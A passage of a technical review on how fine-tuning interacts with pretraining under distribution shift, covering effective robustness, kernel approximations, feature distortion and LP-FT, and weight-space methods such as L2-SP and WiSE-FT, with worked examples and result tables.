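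Natural test sets differ from ImageNet in several ways at once, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also constructed four shifts of their own. Two were in-support:

- For the spurious tint shift, they gave half of the training images a faint tint in a color specific to the class and the other half a tint in a random color. In the test images, every tint was random.
- For the label shift, they made 500 of the classes rarer than the other 500 in training, and reversed the proportions in testing.

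The other two shifts were out-of-support. The unseen tint shift added random tints only to the test images, and the flip shift turned the test images upside down.

They fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, CLIP and AugReg, on each training set, updating every weight but preparing the head in different ways. Effective robustness was close to zero on both in-support shifts and substantial on both out-of-support shifts. The flip result is perhaps more informative, because upside-down photographs are presumably rare in pretraining data too, which makes it harder to attribute the result to similar images in that data. However, the baseline was a single network trained from scratch and measured at different epochs, which is more limited than the usual baseline of many separate networks.

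The in-support result has two exceptions, and both make sense in the linear model. When CLIP started from its zero-shot classifier and trained with a low learning rate or for few epochs, it kept substantial effective robustness to the spurious tint because training had not gone far enough for the data to override the starting weights. These settings generally lowered accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, so a developer choosing settings by accuracy on ordinary images would avoid them.

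The other exception appeared when 90% of the training images had the tint specific to their class. Pretrained models then rose somewhat above the line, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of images with random tints. Inputs that are rare enough in fine-tuning are almost unseen, and a pretrained model may extrapolate better from the few examples. They point to the same pattern in earlier work on language models, where pretraining helped with spurious correlations by letting models generalize from a few counterexamples.

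For natural shifts, they divided each test set into in-support and out-of-support groups. They trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet images from shifted ones, and used its output to estimate how likely each shifted image was under the two distributions. An image was out-of-support if it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the shifted distribution. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness in the out-of-support group than in the in-support group. The out-of-support images were also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. When they reweighted these images to match the difficulty of the in-support ones, the advantage shrank but remained large.

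Only 162 of 50,889 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions were in the in-support groups. For ImageNetV2, the method put 8,080 of 10,000 images in the out-of-support group, but pretrained models had very little effective robustness on either group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these images look so much like ImageNet that extrapolation is not the difficulty, and that the set may contain more hard examples. That is plausible, but it means that the classifier alone cannot predict where pretraining will matter, because an image can be statistically distinguishable from the fine-tuning data without differing in a way that affects the answer.

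Pretraining can also make the outcome worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model pretrained on ImageNet, where tennis balls are a class, was highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where they are not. A model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch was not particularly sensitive to them. If tennis balls appeared in the test images, the pretrained model would be less robust than the one trained from scratch. The theorem allows for this, since w₂ is preserved whether it is good or bad.

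### Correcting the data and leaving the rest to pretraining

If the rule is right, removing a bias from the fine-tuning data and starting from pretrained weights should correct different mistakes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images. The training images dated from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and models tend to do worse in regions with few training images. Pretraining gave some effective robustness, and so did retraining the last layer on data that weighted the regions equally. Combining them gave more than either alone. The two methods corrected few of the same images, as the rule predicts. They overlapped more in a similar test on altered CIFAR-10 images, possibly because every test image there posed both problems.

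A second experiment trained models to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can score well by using gender as a clue but fail on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave very little effective robustness, measured here by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair color.

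Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made a set of 64 images, with 32 photographs of women and an edited copy of each in which the hair was changed from blond to brown or black, or the reverse. This removed the bias, because only hair color could predict the label. Fine-tuning CLIP on the set produced a model with both high accuracy and high effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on such edited photographs were also robust, but they needed many more examples to reach a similar accuracy. Although the set contained no men, the pretrained model generalized from women to men better than the models trained from scratch did.

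The evidence from language models trained on biased data is less consistent. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) post-trained models on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, with a spurious correlation in either 10% or 90% of the data. They tried imitation of example answers and two methods that learn from preferences. Models often, but not always, got worse with the stronger correlation, and no method was always best. Pretraining evidently does not reliably protect models from biased post-training data. Measuring how much it does protect them would require a comparison with models that had no pretraining.

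### From a linear model to a deep network

A deep network's output is not a linear function of its weights, but it is nearly linear for small enough changes to them. If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, something close to the theorem should therefore hold. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, make this precise. Write θ₀ for the pretrained weights and ∇f(x; θ₀) for the gradient of the output at x, meaning how much each weight would change that output. Fine-tuning shows kernel behavior if two conditions hold: the change in the output is close to its first-order approximation, and the gradients stay close to what they were before fine-tuning. A gradient descent step on training example x_t then changes the output for any other input x by about −η χ_t K(x, x_t), where

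K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

Here η is the step size, and χ_t is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which is large when the model is badly wrong about x_t. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are from the point of view of the weights. Adding up the steps gives

f(x; θ_T) ≈ f(x; θ₀) − η Σ χ_t K(x, x_t).

The fine-tuned output on an input x is the pretrained output plus a correction, and each training example contributes to the correction in proportion to its similarity to x. In a linear model the gradient is the input, so the similarity K(x, x′) is x·x′, which gives the same result as the theorem. The input (0, 1) has zero similarity to the training input (1, 0) and gets no correction, while (1, 1) has a similarity of 1 and gets the same correction as the training input.

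In this formula, the pretrained weights supply the output that fine-tuning corrects. They also determine the similarities between inputs, and therefore which inputs the correction affects. In a deep network, two inputs that a person would consider unrelated can have similar gradients, and pretraining determines whether they do.

Similarity is also rarely zero in practice, because all inputs pass through many of the same weights. The model in the logistic example could have a bias, a constant b added to every output. With w₁ and b both starting at zero, training on (1, 0) raises them equally until w₁ + b = ln 3, so b ends at 0.55. The two models then give (0, 1) probabilities of 0.93 and 0.19 instead of 0.88 and 0.12. The starting point still decides the answer, but fine-tuning has affected an input that shares only the constant with the training data.

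*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that when every example in a curated dataset comes from the same persona, fine-tuning shifts the model toward that persona on every prompt, including prompts on topics the dataset never mentions. If so, we can't assume that fine-tuning left the model's behavior on a new topic unchanged. Training on medical answers in a condescending tone, for example, could also make a model condescending about gardening.

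### When the approximation fails

Malladi and colleagues tested the kernel account on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per label, using RoBERTa-base, a small language model pretrained to fill in missing words. A classifier built from the kernel alone, without changing the network, consistently came within 10% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 tasks. On 8 of these, fine-tuning also showed kernel behavior. With 16 examples per label, the kernel scored 88.3% on one sentiment task, against 89.0% for fine-tuning, but only 56.0% against 80.3% on a task that involved classifying questions by type.

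Malladi and colleagues set a fairly generous standard for kernel behavior. A linearized model had to reproduce only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, a threshold they chose by hand. Fine-tuning can therefore count as kernel behavior even when the linear argument misses a good deal of its effect.

The theory ties success to how well pretraining has prepared the model for the task. If a wide enough pretrained network would solve the task almost perfectly before any fine-tuning, χ starts close to zero and a small change to the weights is enough. A prompt can create this situation by turning the task into something familiar. For a film review, the prompt might be "It was" followed by a blank, which the model fills with "great" or "terrible". A head with random weights cannot create this situation, because its first answers are arbitrary however good the features are.

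The failures mostly fit this explanation. The kernel did poorly at classifying questions, where the prompt was only a colon and gave the model little indication of the task. It also did poorly on two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, where the prompt produced ungrammatical text. The learning rate caused another kind of failure. The kernel could sort news articles by topic, but the learning rate that gave the best accuracy with Adam took the network out of the range where the approximation holds. Developers usually choose whichever settings score best, so fine-tuning may change the network more than a little even when a small change would be enough for the task.

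More recent tests of the linear approximation give mixed results. In *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024), fine-tuning moved the weights by about 0.25% of their size, and the approximation's relative squared error was between 0.00001 and 0.001. This test favored the approximation because the starting model had already trained on all the tasks together. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) defends the same approximation for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

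Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found a larger discrepancy. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and compared each model with its linearized version. On a sentiment task, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.54. If that is an average per example in natural units, it is about the gap between a prediction of 100% and one of 58%. Adding a moderately strong penalty on distance from the pretrained weights reduced the divergence to 0.43 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.2% compared with 91.6%. A penalty five times stronger reduced it to 0.32 but lowered accuracy by about two points. Weak penalties slightly increased the divergence, although they kept the weights closer to their starting values. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't automatically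 stay in the linear range, and a penalty can bring it closer to that range without bringing it fully inside.

Both sets of RoBERTa experiments measured the approximation on examples of the task the model was fine-tuned on. The approximation could be more or less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, where, according to the theorem, pretraining decides the outcome. It should be least accurate when fine-tuning changes the features substantially, because the similarities in K then change during training and the pretrained weights no longer determine which inputs the corrections affect. The experiments also used either a few dozen examples per label or a small set of added weights. Post-training a modern assistant involves far more data and several successive objectives, so the linear argument is a much less reliable guide to what remains of pretraining afterward.

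## Why can full fine-tuning do worse on shifted data than training only the last layer?

The linear argument about pretrained weights is least reliable when fine-tuning changes a network's features. Kumar and colleagues study that case and find that on large shifts, full fine-tuning often scores below linear probing, which trains only the last layer, or head. They attribute this to feature distortion. Full fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data but leaves the features of other inputs nearly as they were. It fits the head to the changed features, so the head predicts poorly on the other inputs. They prove this for a small linear network. Their experiments on image classifiers mostly agree, but some later experiments conflict with them, and the effect looks much weaker in language models.

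### A head and features that move together

Kumar and colleagues analyze the simplest network with both a head and features:

f(x) = vᵀBx.

The matrix B turns the d numbers in the input x into k features, and v is the head as before. For a training example with target y and squared loss (y − vᵀBx)², the gradients are

∇_B = −2(y − vᵀBx) v xᵀ and ∇_v = −2(y − vᵀBx) Bx.

The gradient for B ends in xᵀ, where x is a training input, so training doesn't change the features Bu for any direction u at right angles to all the training inputs. The logistic-regression theorem relies on the same fact, but its model has only one layer, so the output on u also stays fixed. In the two-layer model, the output on u is vᵀBu, which changes when v does.

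Suppose the true function is 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂ and pretraining produced the single feature B₀ = (0.6, 0.8). This feature is perfect, because doubling it gives the true function. The only training input is (1, 0), with target 1.2.

Linear probing keeps B₀ fixed and fits v so that 0.6v = 1.2, which gives v = 2. On the unseen input (0, 1), the model predicts 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which is correct even though x₂ was zero in training.

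Full fine-tuning starts from the same B₀ and a new head, v = 0. The gradient for B is proportional to v, so at first only the head moves. Once v is positive, the first entry of B, b₁, grows too. Both changes raise the output on (1, 0), so the model fits that input before v reaches 2. With very small steps, v² minus the squared length of B stays at its starting value, 0 − 1 = −1. The second entry of B stays at 0.8, so v² − b₁² = −0.36. A perfect fit also requires vb₁ = 1.2, so v ≈ 1.02 and B ≈ (1.18, 0.8). The model now gets (1, 0) right but predicts 1.02 × 0.8 ≈ 0.81 on (0, 1), about half the correct value.

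Stopping early would not help, because v rises steadily from 0 to 1.02 and the prediction on (0, 1) rises with it, never passing 0.81. A better initial head would help. Starting from v = 1 gives a final prediction of 1.00, and starting from v = 2 gives exactly 1.6, because the model already fits the training example and training leaves the weights unchanged. A head that starts too large also causes an error, as when starting from v = 3 gives a final prediction of about 2.37.

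### The lower bound on OOD error

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers any number of features and training examples. It assumes that the true function has the form v\*ᵀB\*x and that the pretrained features B₀ are within a distance ε of B\*. (They measure this distance after rotating one set of features to match the other as closely as possible, since rotating the features and the head together leaves the model unchanged.) The training inputs must span a subspace S that leaves more than k dimensions uncovered, and the OOD inputs must vary in every direction, including those outside S. At every moment of fine-tuning, the expected squared error on OOD inputs then satisfies

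√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

Here w\* is the list of weights that the true function gives to the inputs. The factor σ_min(Σ) measures how much the OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ is the largest principal angle between the directions the pretrained features respond to and the directions outside S, so cos θ is zero if some combination of the features responds only to directions in the training data. The remaining quantity, φ, measures how badly the initial head is aligned with the best one:

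φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|.

Full fine-tuning must make errors outside the training data if the pretrained features are good (ε is small), the shift is large, and the head's initial weights are far from the correct ones.

The bound is correct but rather loose in the worked example. The example needs a third input, which both the true function and B₀ ignore, to meet the bound's condition on dimensions. It has cos θ = 0.8, k = 1, ‖w\*‖ = 2, ε = 0 and φ = 4. If the OOD inputs vary equally in all directions with σ_min(Σ) = 1, the bound is 0.8 × 4/9 ≈ 0.36, while the actual root-mean-square error is 1.6 − 0.81 = 0.79.

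The proof shows that fine-tuning cannot do well both inside and outside S. Features outside S keep their pretrained values, so low error there requires a head close to v\*. A random or zero head usually starts far from v\*. The conserved quantity ties the head's movement to that of the features, so moving the head that far also changes the features inside S, and the model then makes errors on inputs like the training data. In the example, the model fits the training input but is wrong elsewhere.

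The minus sign before ε oddly means that worse features weaken the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues explain that errors in the pretrained features and errors from fine-tuning could in principle cancel, although they consider this unlikely. They prove error in only some directions outside S, and conjecture that it occurs in all of them.

Under similar conditions, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning as B₀ approaches B\*. On ID data, full fine-tuning has the lower error. If the pretrained features are slightly wrong, no head on top of them fits the training data exactly, but full fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does.

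The dependence on φ suggests training the head first, then updating every weight. Kumar and colleagues call this LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning). They prove that LP-FT has no OOD error when the pretrained features are perfect, for the same reason that no weights change in the example when v starts at 2. They have no such proof for imperfect features, so the support for using LP-FT in practice comes from experiments.

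### Results on ten shifted test sets

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten distribution shifts, using image networks pretrained on captioned or unlabeled images. They chose training settings by in-distribution accuracy and averaged three runs, except on ImageNet, where they ran each setting once.

| Fine-tuning data | Shifted test data | Full fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
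| CIFAR-10 | STL, pictures from another source in nearly the same classes | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replication | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30, groups such as "fruit" and "insect" | Other members of the same groups | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17, groups of animals such as "bear" | Other members of the same groups | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 |
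| Satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a close replication | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, paintings and other renditions | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, photographs selected for being hard to classify | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 |

Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on ID data, compared with 82.9% for probing, but it was about 7 points worse on shifted data. LP-FT had the best average on both, with 85.7% on ID data and 68.9% on shifted data. Full fine-tuning beat probing on only two shifts, the close replications CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. These exceptions support the theory, which predicts a disadvantage only for large shifts.

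Most of the average gap comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which together contribute about 60 of the 69 points that separate the two columns. On the other seven test sets, probing leads by only 1.2 points on average. DomainNet is a doubtful case because full fine-tuning did worse there even on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), possibly because the training set had only about 20,000 images. Some of full fine-tuning's shortfall on photographs may therefore be ordinary overfitting.

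Overfitting does not seem to explain the whole result. Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time choosing each method's settings, including when to stop full fine-tuning, by its accuracy on the shifted test data. That data shouldn't be used for tuning in practice, but using it here shows the best each method could have done. Full fine-tuning rose only to 61.3%, while probing reached 67.1%. The ranking of the two methods changed on only one test set, the satellite images.

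LP-FT also keeps its advantage when in-distribution accuracy is equal. At checkpoints where LP-FT and full fine-tuning both scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%. LP-FT therefore has higher effective robustness on this shift. Few of the techniques that Taori and colleagues tested improved effective robustness on natural shifts.

Other ways of preserving the pretrained features also helped. On Living-17, full fine-tuning reached 77.7% OOD accuracy in this comparison. Training the head with a learning rate ten times higher reached 80.4%, and freezing the pretrained network while training a second network beside it reached 81.0%. LP-FT reached 82.6%.

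### How far the features moved

To test the mechanism, Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's features moved during fine-tuning. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution (ID) images by an average of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution (OOD) images by 0.0167. LP-FT, which trains the last layer before fine-tuning the whole model, moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. Across five datasets, ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was full fine-tuning on the satellite images.

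The OOD features moved less than the ID ones, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small. In the linear model, the features of an input at right angles to the training data do not move at all, whereas on Living-17 the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID ones. The distances also don't show whether the features moved in compatible directions. If ID and OOD features had all shifted in the same way, a head trained on the ID features could have classified both. The measurements therefore support the idea that fine-tuning affects the two groups unequally, but they don't show that the difference is large enough to cause the loss in accuracy. *FACT* (2026), which applies the same gradient argument to choosing which images to label for fine-tuning, also describes the linear analysis as a simplification.

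### What the fine-tuned model inherits

In the worked example, the fine-tuned model's feature for (0, 1) is still 0.8, unchanged from pretraining. The answer is wrong because the head multiplies this feature by 1.02 instead of 2. If pretraining had produced the weights (0.6, −0.8), the same fine-tuning would have given −0.81 instead of 0.81. So the sign of the answer comes from the pretrained weights, and much of its size from fine-tuning.

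A model can therefore fail on shifted data even when pretraining gave it the features it needs and fine-tuning didn't erase them. Retraining the head would not necessarily fix the problem. With B = (1.18, 0.8), a head of 2 gives the correct answer on (0, 1) but predicts 2.36 on (1, 0), where the correct answer is 1.2. No single head in this example is correct on both inputs, although a network with many features might have one that is.

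Feature distortion does not explain every loss of robustness during fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a network on ImageNet with its features frozen, and it still lost its advantage on ImageNetV2, so distortion cannot have been the cause. ImageNetV2 is also one of the two sets on which probing did worse than full fine-tuning. Distortion better explains losses on sketches and paintings than losses on close replications of the training data.

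### When full fine-tuning wins

The theory requires good pretrained features, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 comparison with worse ones. They used a network from an older pretraining method, with 10% lower ImageNet accuracy. This time full fine-tuning beat probing on ID images and also on OOD images, where it scored 71% to probing's 66%. This makes sense if the pretrained features need correcting, because probing cannot change them.

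That condition makes the theory harder to apply in advance, since nobody knows B\* for a real task. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, also fine-tuned a network of the same design and pretraining method on CIFAR-10 and tested it on STL and CIFAR-10.1. Full fine-tuning beat probing on both sets, by about 8 points on one and 4 on the other. For STL this reverses the earlier result. Probing did better on shifted data by 35 points on DomainNet and 10 on Living-17, although on DomainNet full fine-tuning was again much worse on ID images too.

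Trivedi and colleagues connect the pattern to how much each task requires the features to change. They measured how similar the features were before and after training, with a score of 1 meaning no change. After LP-FT, the score was 0.99 for Living-17 and 0.92 for DomainNet, but 0.79 for CIFAR-10. Living-17 is a subset of ImageNet, the source of the pretraining images, so its features unsurprisingly needed little adjustment. Starting with a trained head was evidently not enough to preserve the features, because to get good results from LP-FT on Living-17 and DomainNet, they also had to use very small learning rates and freeze some of the network's normalization settings.

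*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on average. Across seven fine-tuning methods and six training domains, full fine-tuning had the highest OOD accuracy, at 73%, and linear probing had the lowest, at 61%. Methods other than probing differed little. These domains may have needed features that pretraining had not supplied in a form the head could use. The result shows that freezing the features does not always make a model more robust.

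Preserving features also does not guarantee other desirable behavior. Trivedi and colleagues found that LP-FT had the best average rank for accuracy on both ID and OOD data, but full fine-tuning ranked higher for resisting adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image meant to fool a model). On DomainNet, full fine-tuning kept 42% accuracy under attack, while LP-FT kept only 19%. Trivedi and colleagues attribute some of these failures to simplicity bias, networks' tendency to rely on simple features even when more complex ones are more reliable.

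They tested for this bias by pairing each CIFAR-10 picture with a handwritten digit that nearly always matched its class, so that a bird usually came with a 2. A model can score well in training by reading the digit and ignoring the picture, but it fails when the digits are random. The existing methods, including LP-FT, were prone to using this shortcut. Training a head first protects the pretrained features, but the head may still learn to rely on the wrong ones. Modifying the first stage to discourage the shortcut helped to some extent.

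### Language models with a new head

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extend the theory to larger networks with the same linear approximation that Malladi and colleagues used. Under this approximation, fine-tuning changes the features of an input x by

η Σ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ.

As before, η is the step size. V₀ is the initial head, δᵢ is the initial error on the training input xᵢ, and Θ is a similarity between inputs like the kernel K, but calculated for the features instead of the output. For a linear network, Θ is zero when x is at right angles to the training inputs, which reproduces the result of Kumar and colleagues.

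The formula suggests two reasons why LP-FT moves the features less. Training the head first makes the errors δᵢ smaller, and it also makes the head much larger. Part of the change in the output grows with the square of the head's size, while the change in the features grows only in proportion to it, so a large head can correct the output with small changes to the features. Tomihari and Sato checked this in RoBERTa-base by rescaling the head before full fine-tuning, and larger heads led almost consistently to smaller feature changes. Larger heads can also make the model overconfident, although rescaling its outputs afterwards largely corrects this.

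The accuracy results are less favorable to the theory. Tomihari and Sato trained the model to classify Amazon reviews by sentiment, then tested it on three other collections of text. Probing was less accurate than full fine-tuning on all three, scoring 42.7%, 50.0% and 56.8% against 44.3%, 52.2% and 72.5%. It was also 5.6 points behind on new Amazon reviews, which suggests that the pretrained features were not good enough for a head alone to classify sentiment from them.

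LP-FT scored 45.4%, 52.0% and 73.8%, slightly better than full fine-tuning on two collections and slightly worse on the third. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, even though LP-FT reduced the movement of the features on these texts by 86% to 90%. If distortion were the main cause of the errors on shifted text, such a large reduction should have improved accuracy more. LP-FT may help more on other language tasks, but this experiment gives little reason to think that distortion is a large problem for language models.

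### Language models that keep their output layer

RoBERTa needed a new head because the experiment turned it into a classifier. Developers who post-train an assistant usually keep the output layer, which pretraining has already fitted to the features. This removes the usual cause of the problem the theorem describes, a random head that has to change a lot during training. The features can still change, because post-training often uses target answers to which the pretrained model assigns low probability, and the errors that drive the gradient can then be large at the start.

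When the head is already fitted, full fine-tuning can keep more of the pretrained model's behavior on an unseen input than probing does. In a variation on the worked example, the model starts with B₀ = (0.6, 0.8) and the fitted head v = 2, and is trained to output 1.8 on (1, 0), where it currently outputs 1.2. Probing raises v to 3, which changes the output on (0, 1) from 1.6 to 2.4. Full fine-tuning ends near v = 2.09 and B = (0.86, 0.8), which changes the output on (0, 1) only to 1.67.

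Whether that is good depends on what the developers want. If the new behavior should apply everywhere, as politeness taught in English presumably should carry over to Portuguese, the right answer on (0, 1) is 2.4 and full fine-tuning has failed to generalize. If it should apply only to inputs like the training example, the right answer is still 1.6 and probing has changed too much. We can't infer from a model with a single feature how a large language model would handle this, but the model does show that poor accuracy on shifted data is different from the loss of pretrained behavior.

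The closest equivalent in image models is a classifier built from CLIP's captions, which also needs no random head. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) fine-tunes such classifiers with the contrastive loss used in CLIP's pretraining instead of the usual classification loss. This simple method consistently outperformed methods designed for fine-tuning these models. The paper describes the reason as an open challenge. A caption-based classifier can start with a well-fitted head with either loss, so distortion from a random head seems unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

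Yang and Park provide some evidence from small language models that keep their output layer. They pretrained 278 models on geometric facts about cities, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each to give the angle between two lines connecting cities. Each training question used cities from only one of two regions, while the OOD questions mixed the regions. The median accuracy on new questions of the same kind as the training questions was 89%, but OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Models whose weights moved less during fine-tuning tended to generalize better, with a correlation of −0.40 between total movement and OOD accuracy.

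Yang and Park explain this correlation by suggesting that models with poor pretrained features have to reshape them to fit the task, while models with good features can learn it with little change. Large changes would then be a sign that the features were poor to begin with. The correlation also fits Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion, in which the changes themselves damage good features.

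A second experiment suggests that good features matter. When Yang and Park supplied each city's true coordinates inside the network during both pretraining and fine-tuning, average OOD accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. Supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. Full fine-tuning can thus generalize well when good features are available. But because the coordinates were still supplied during fine-tuning, the experiment does not test whether fine-tuning would otherwise have preserved good features.

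## Does staying close to the pretrained model preserve its behavior?

Yang and Park's small language models generalized better when their weights moved less during fine-tuning. If the smaller movement caused the improvement, developers could preserve a pretrained model's behavior by limiting how far its weights move. Several methods do this, and most of them reduce the damage to that behavior. However, the distance between weights only weakly predicts how much a model forgets. The distance between outputs is a better predictor, but developers can't measure it on unseen inputs, which are the concern here.

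### Distance between weights and distance between outputs

The simplest measure of how far a model has moved is the Euclidean distance ‖θ − θ₀‖ between its new weights θ and its pretrained weights θ₀. The alternative is to compare what the two models do. For each prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y, and the usual way to compare two such distributions p and q is the KL divergence:

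KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on the order in which they are compared. If the pretrained model π₀ assigns two answers probabilities of 50% each and the fine-tuned model π assigns them 90% and 10%, the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), is 0.51 and the reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀), is 0.37.

Weights can move a long way without changing any output. In the two-layer network with output vᵀBx, doubling the features B and halving the head v leaves every prediction the same. For small movements, the linear approximation shows what else matters besides distance:

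f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ ‖∇f(x; θ₀)‖ · ‖θ − θ₀‖ · cos ψ.

The first factor is how sensitive the output on x is to the weights. The last, cos ψ, measures how closely the change in weights lines up with the direction that affects that output. Two fine-tuned models can be equally far from the pretrained weights even though only one gives a different answer on x than the pretrained model.

### A shared basin

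Fine-tuned networks tend to stay fairly close to their pretrained weights. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on chest X-rays and on several styles of picture from DomainNet. On clip art, a fine-tuned network ended at a distance of 157 from the pretrained weights. Two fine-tuned networks ended 178 apart, while two networks trained from random weights ended 822 apart. The difference was much smaller for X-rays, where the fine-tuned pair ended 200 apart and the randomly initialized pair 255.

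Neyshabur and colleagues tested the networks that lie on the straight line between two trained ones, with weights (1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂ for λ between 0 and 1. Performance collapsed partway along the line between two networks trained from scratch, even if both had started from the same random weights, but there was no such drop between two fine-tuned networks. They conclude that pretrained weights lead fine-tuning into a single basin, roughly a convex region where the loss is low and nearly constant, with higher loss just outside.

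That loss is measured on the fine-tuning task, so models in the same basin can still behave differently on other inputs. In the toy cat-and-dog classifier, the weights (1, 0) and (1, −3) fit the daytime photos equally well, and so does every point on the line between them. No barrier separates the two models, but they give opposite answers for every dog at night. The features can also change a lot within a basin. On the X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues found that the similarity between the fine-tuned and pretrained features fell from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last block of layers, where 1 means identical.

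### Pulling the weights back

Weight decay adds a penalty of (α/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which pulls even carefully pretrained weights toward zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed pulling them toward their pretrained values w⁰ instead, with the penalty

(α/2)‖w − w⁰‖²,

which they call L2-SP (SP for "starting point"). A new head has no pretrained values, so it keeps ordinary weight decay.

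A single weight shows the difference. Suppose the training loss is ½h(w − w_d)², where w_d is the value that fits the data best and h is how strongly the data favor it. With the L2-SP penalty, the minimum is at

w = (h·w_d + α·w⁰) / (h + α).

If the data contain no information about the weight, h is zero and the weight stays at w⁰ instead of going to zero. If h is much larger than α, the weight ends near w_d. L2-SP therefore gives roughly the result that Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved for logistic regression without weight decay, in which fine-tuning changes only what the data can determine and leaves the rest as it was after pretraining.

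Li and colleagues tried this and several related penalties on recognizing objects, indoor scenes and dog breeds. One variant scaled the penalty on each weight's movement by an estimate of how much that weight affects the outputs on the pretraining task. All the penalties that used the pretrained weights as their reference did better than ordinary weight decay, and they recommend the plain version as the default. They mainly measured accuracy on new images from the fine-tuning task, so the results are good evidence that w⁰ is a better reference than zero when labeled images are scarce, but not evidence about shifted images.

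Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did test shifted images. Their method, WiSE-FT, leaves fine-tuning alone and afterwards moves the weights part of the way back:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Here θ₀ is zero-shot CLIP, θ₁ is the same network after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and α = 0.5 halves the distance from the pretrained weights. The results below are for a large CLIP model. The shifted test sets are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

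| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) | ImageNet-A alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Head fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| Head fine-tuned, then averaged (α = 0.5) | 83.7 | 75.9 | 79.7 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| All weights fine-tuned, then averaged (α = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

With all weights fine-tuned, WiSE-FT's average of the zero-shot CLIP and fine-tuned weights is more accurate than either model on ImageNet and on each of the five shifted test sets. Preservation can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only kept CLIP's behavior would do no better than CLIP. WiSE-FT also beat the fine-tuned model by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on wildlife images, although zero-shot CLIP's accuracy was below 30% on both.

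When only the head is fine-tuned, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs, which makes the gain easier to explain. In an invented example where a positive output is correct, CLIP outputs +3 on a sketch and −1 on a photograph, while the fine-tuned model outputs −1 and +4. Each model gets one picture wrong, but their average, +1 and +1.5, gets both right. This requires each model to be more confident where it is better, and Wortsman and colleagues found that CLIP was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ordinary ImageNet images. When the two disagreed, the average's prediction matched CLIP's more often on every shifted set except ImageNetV2.

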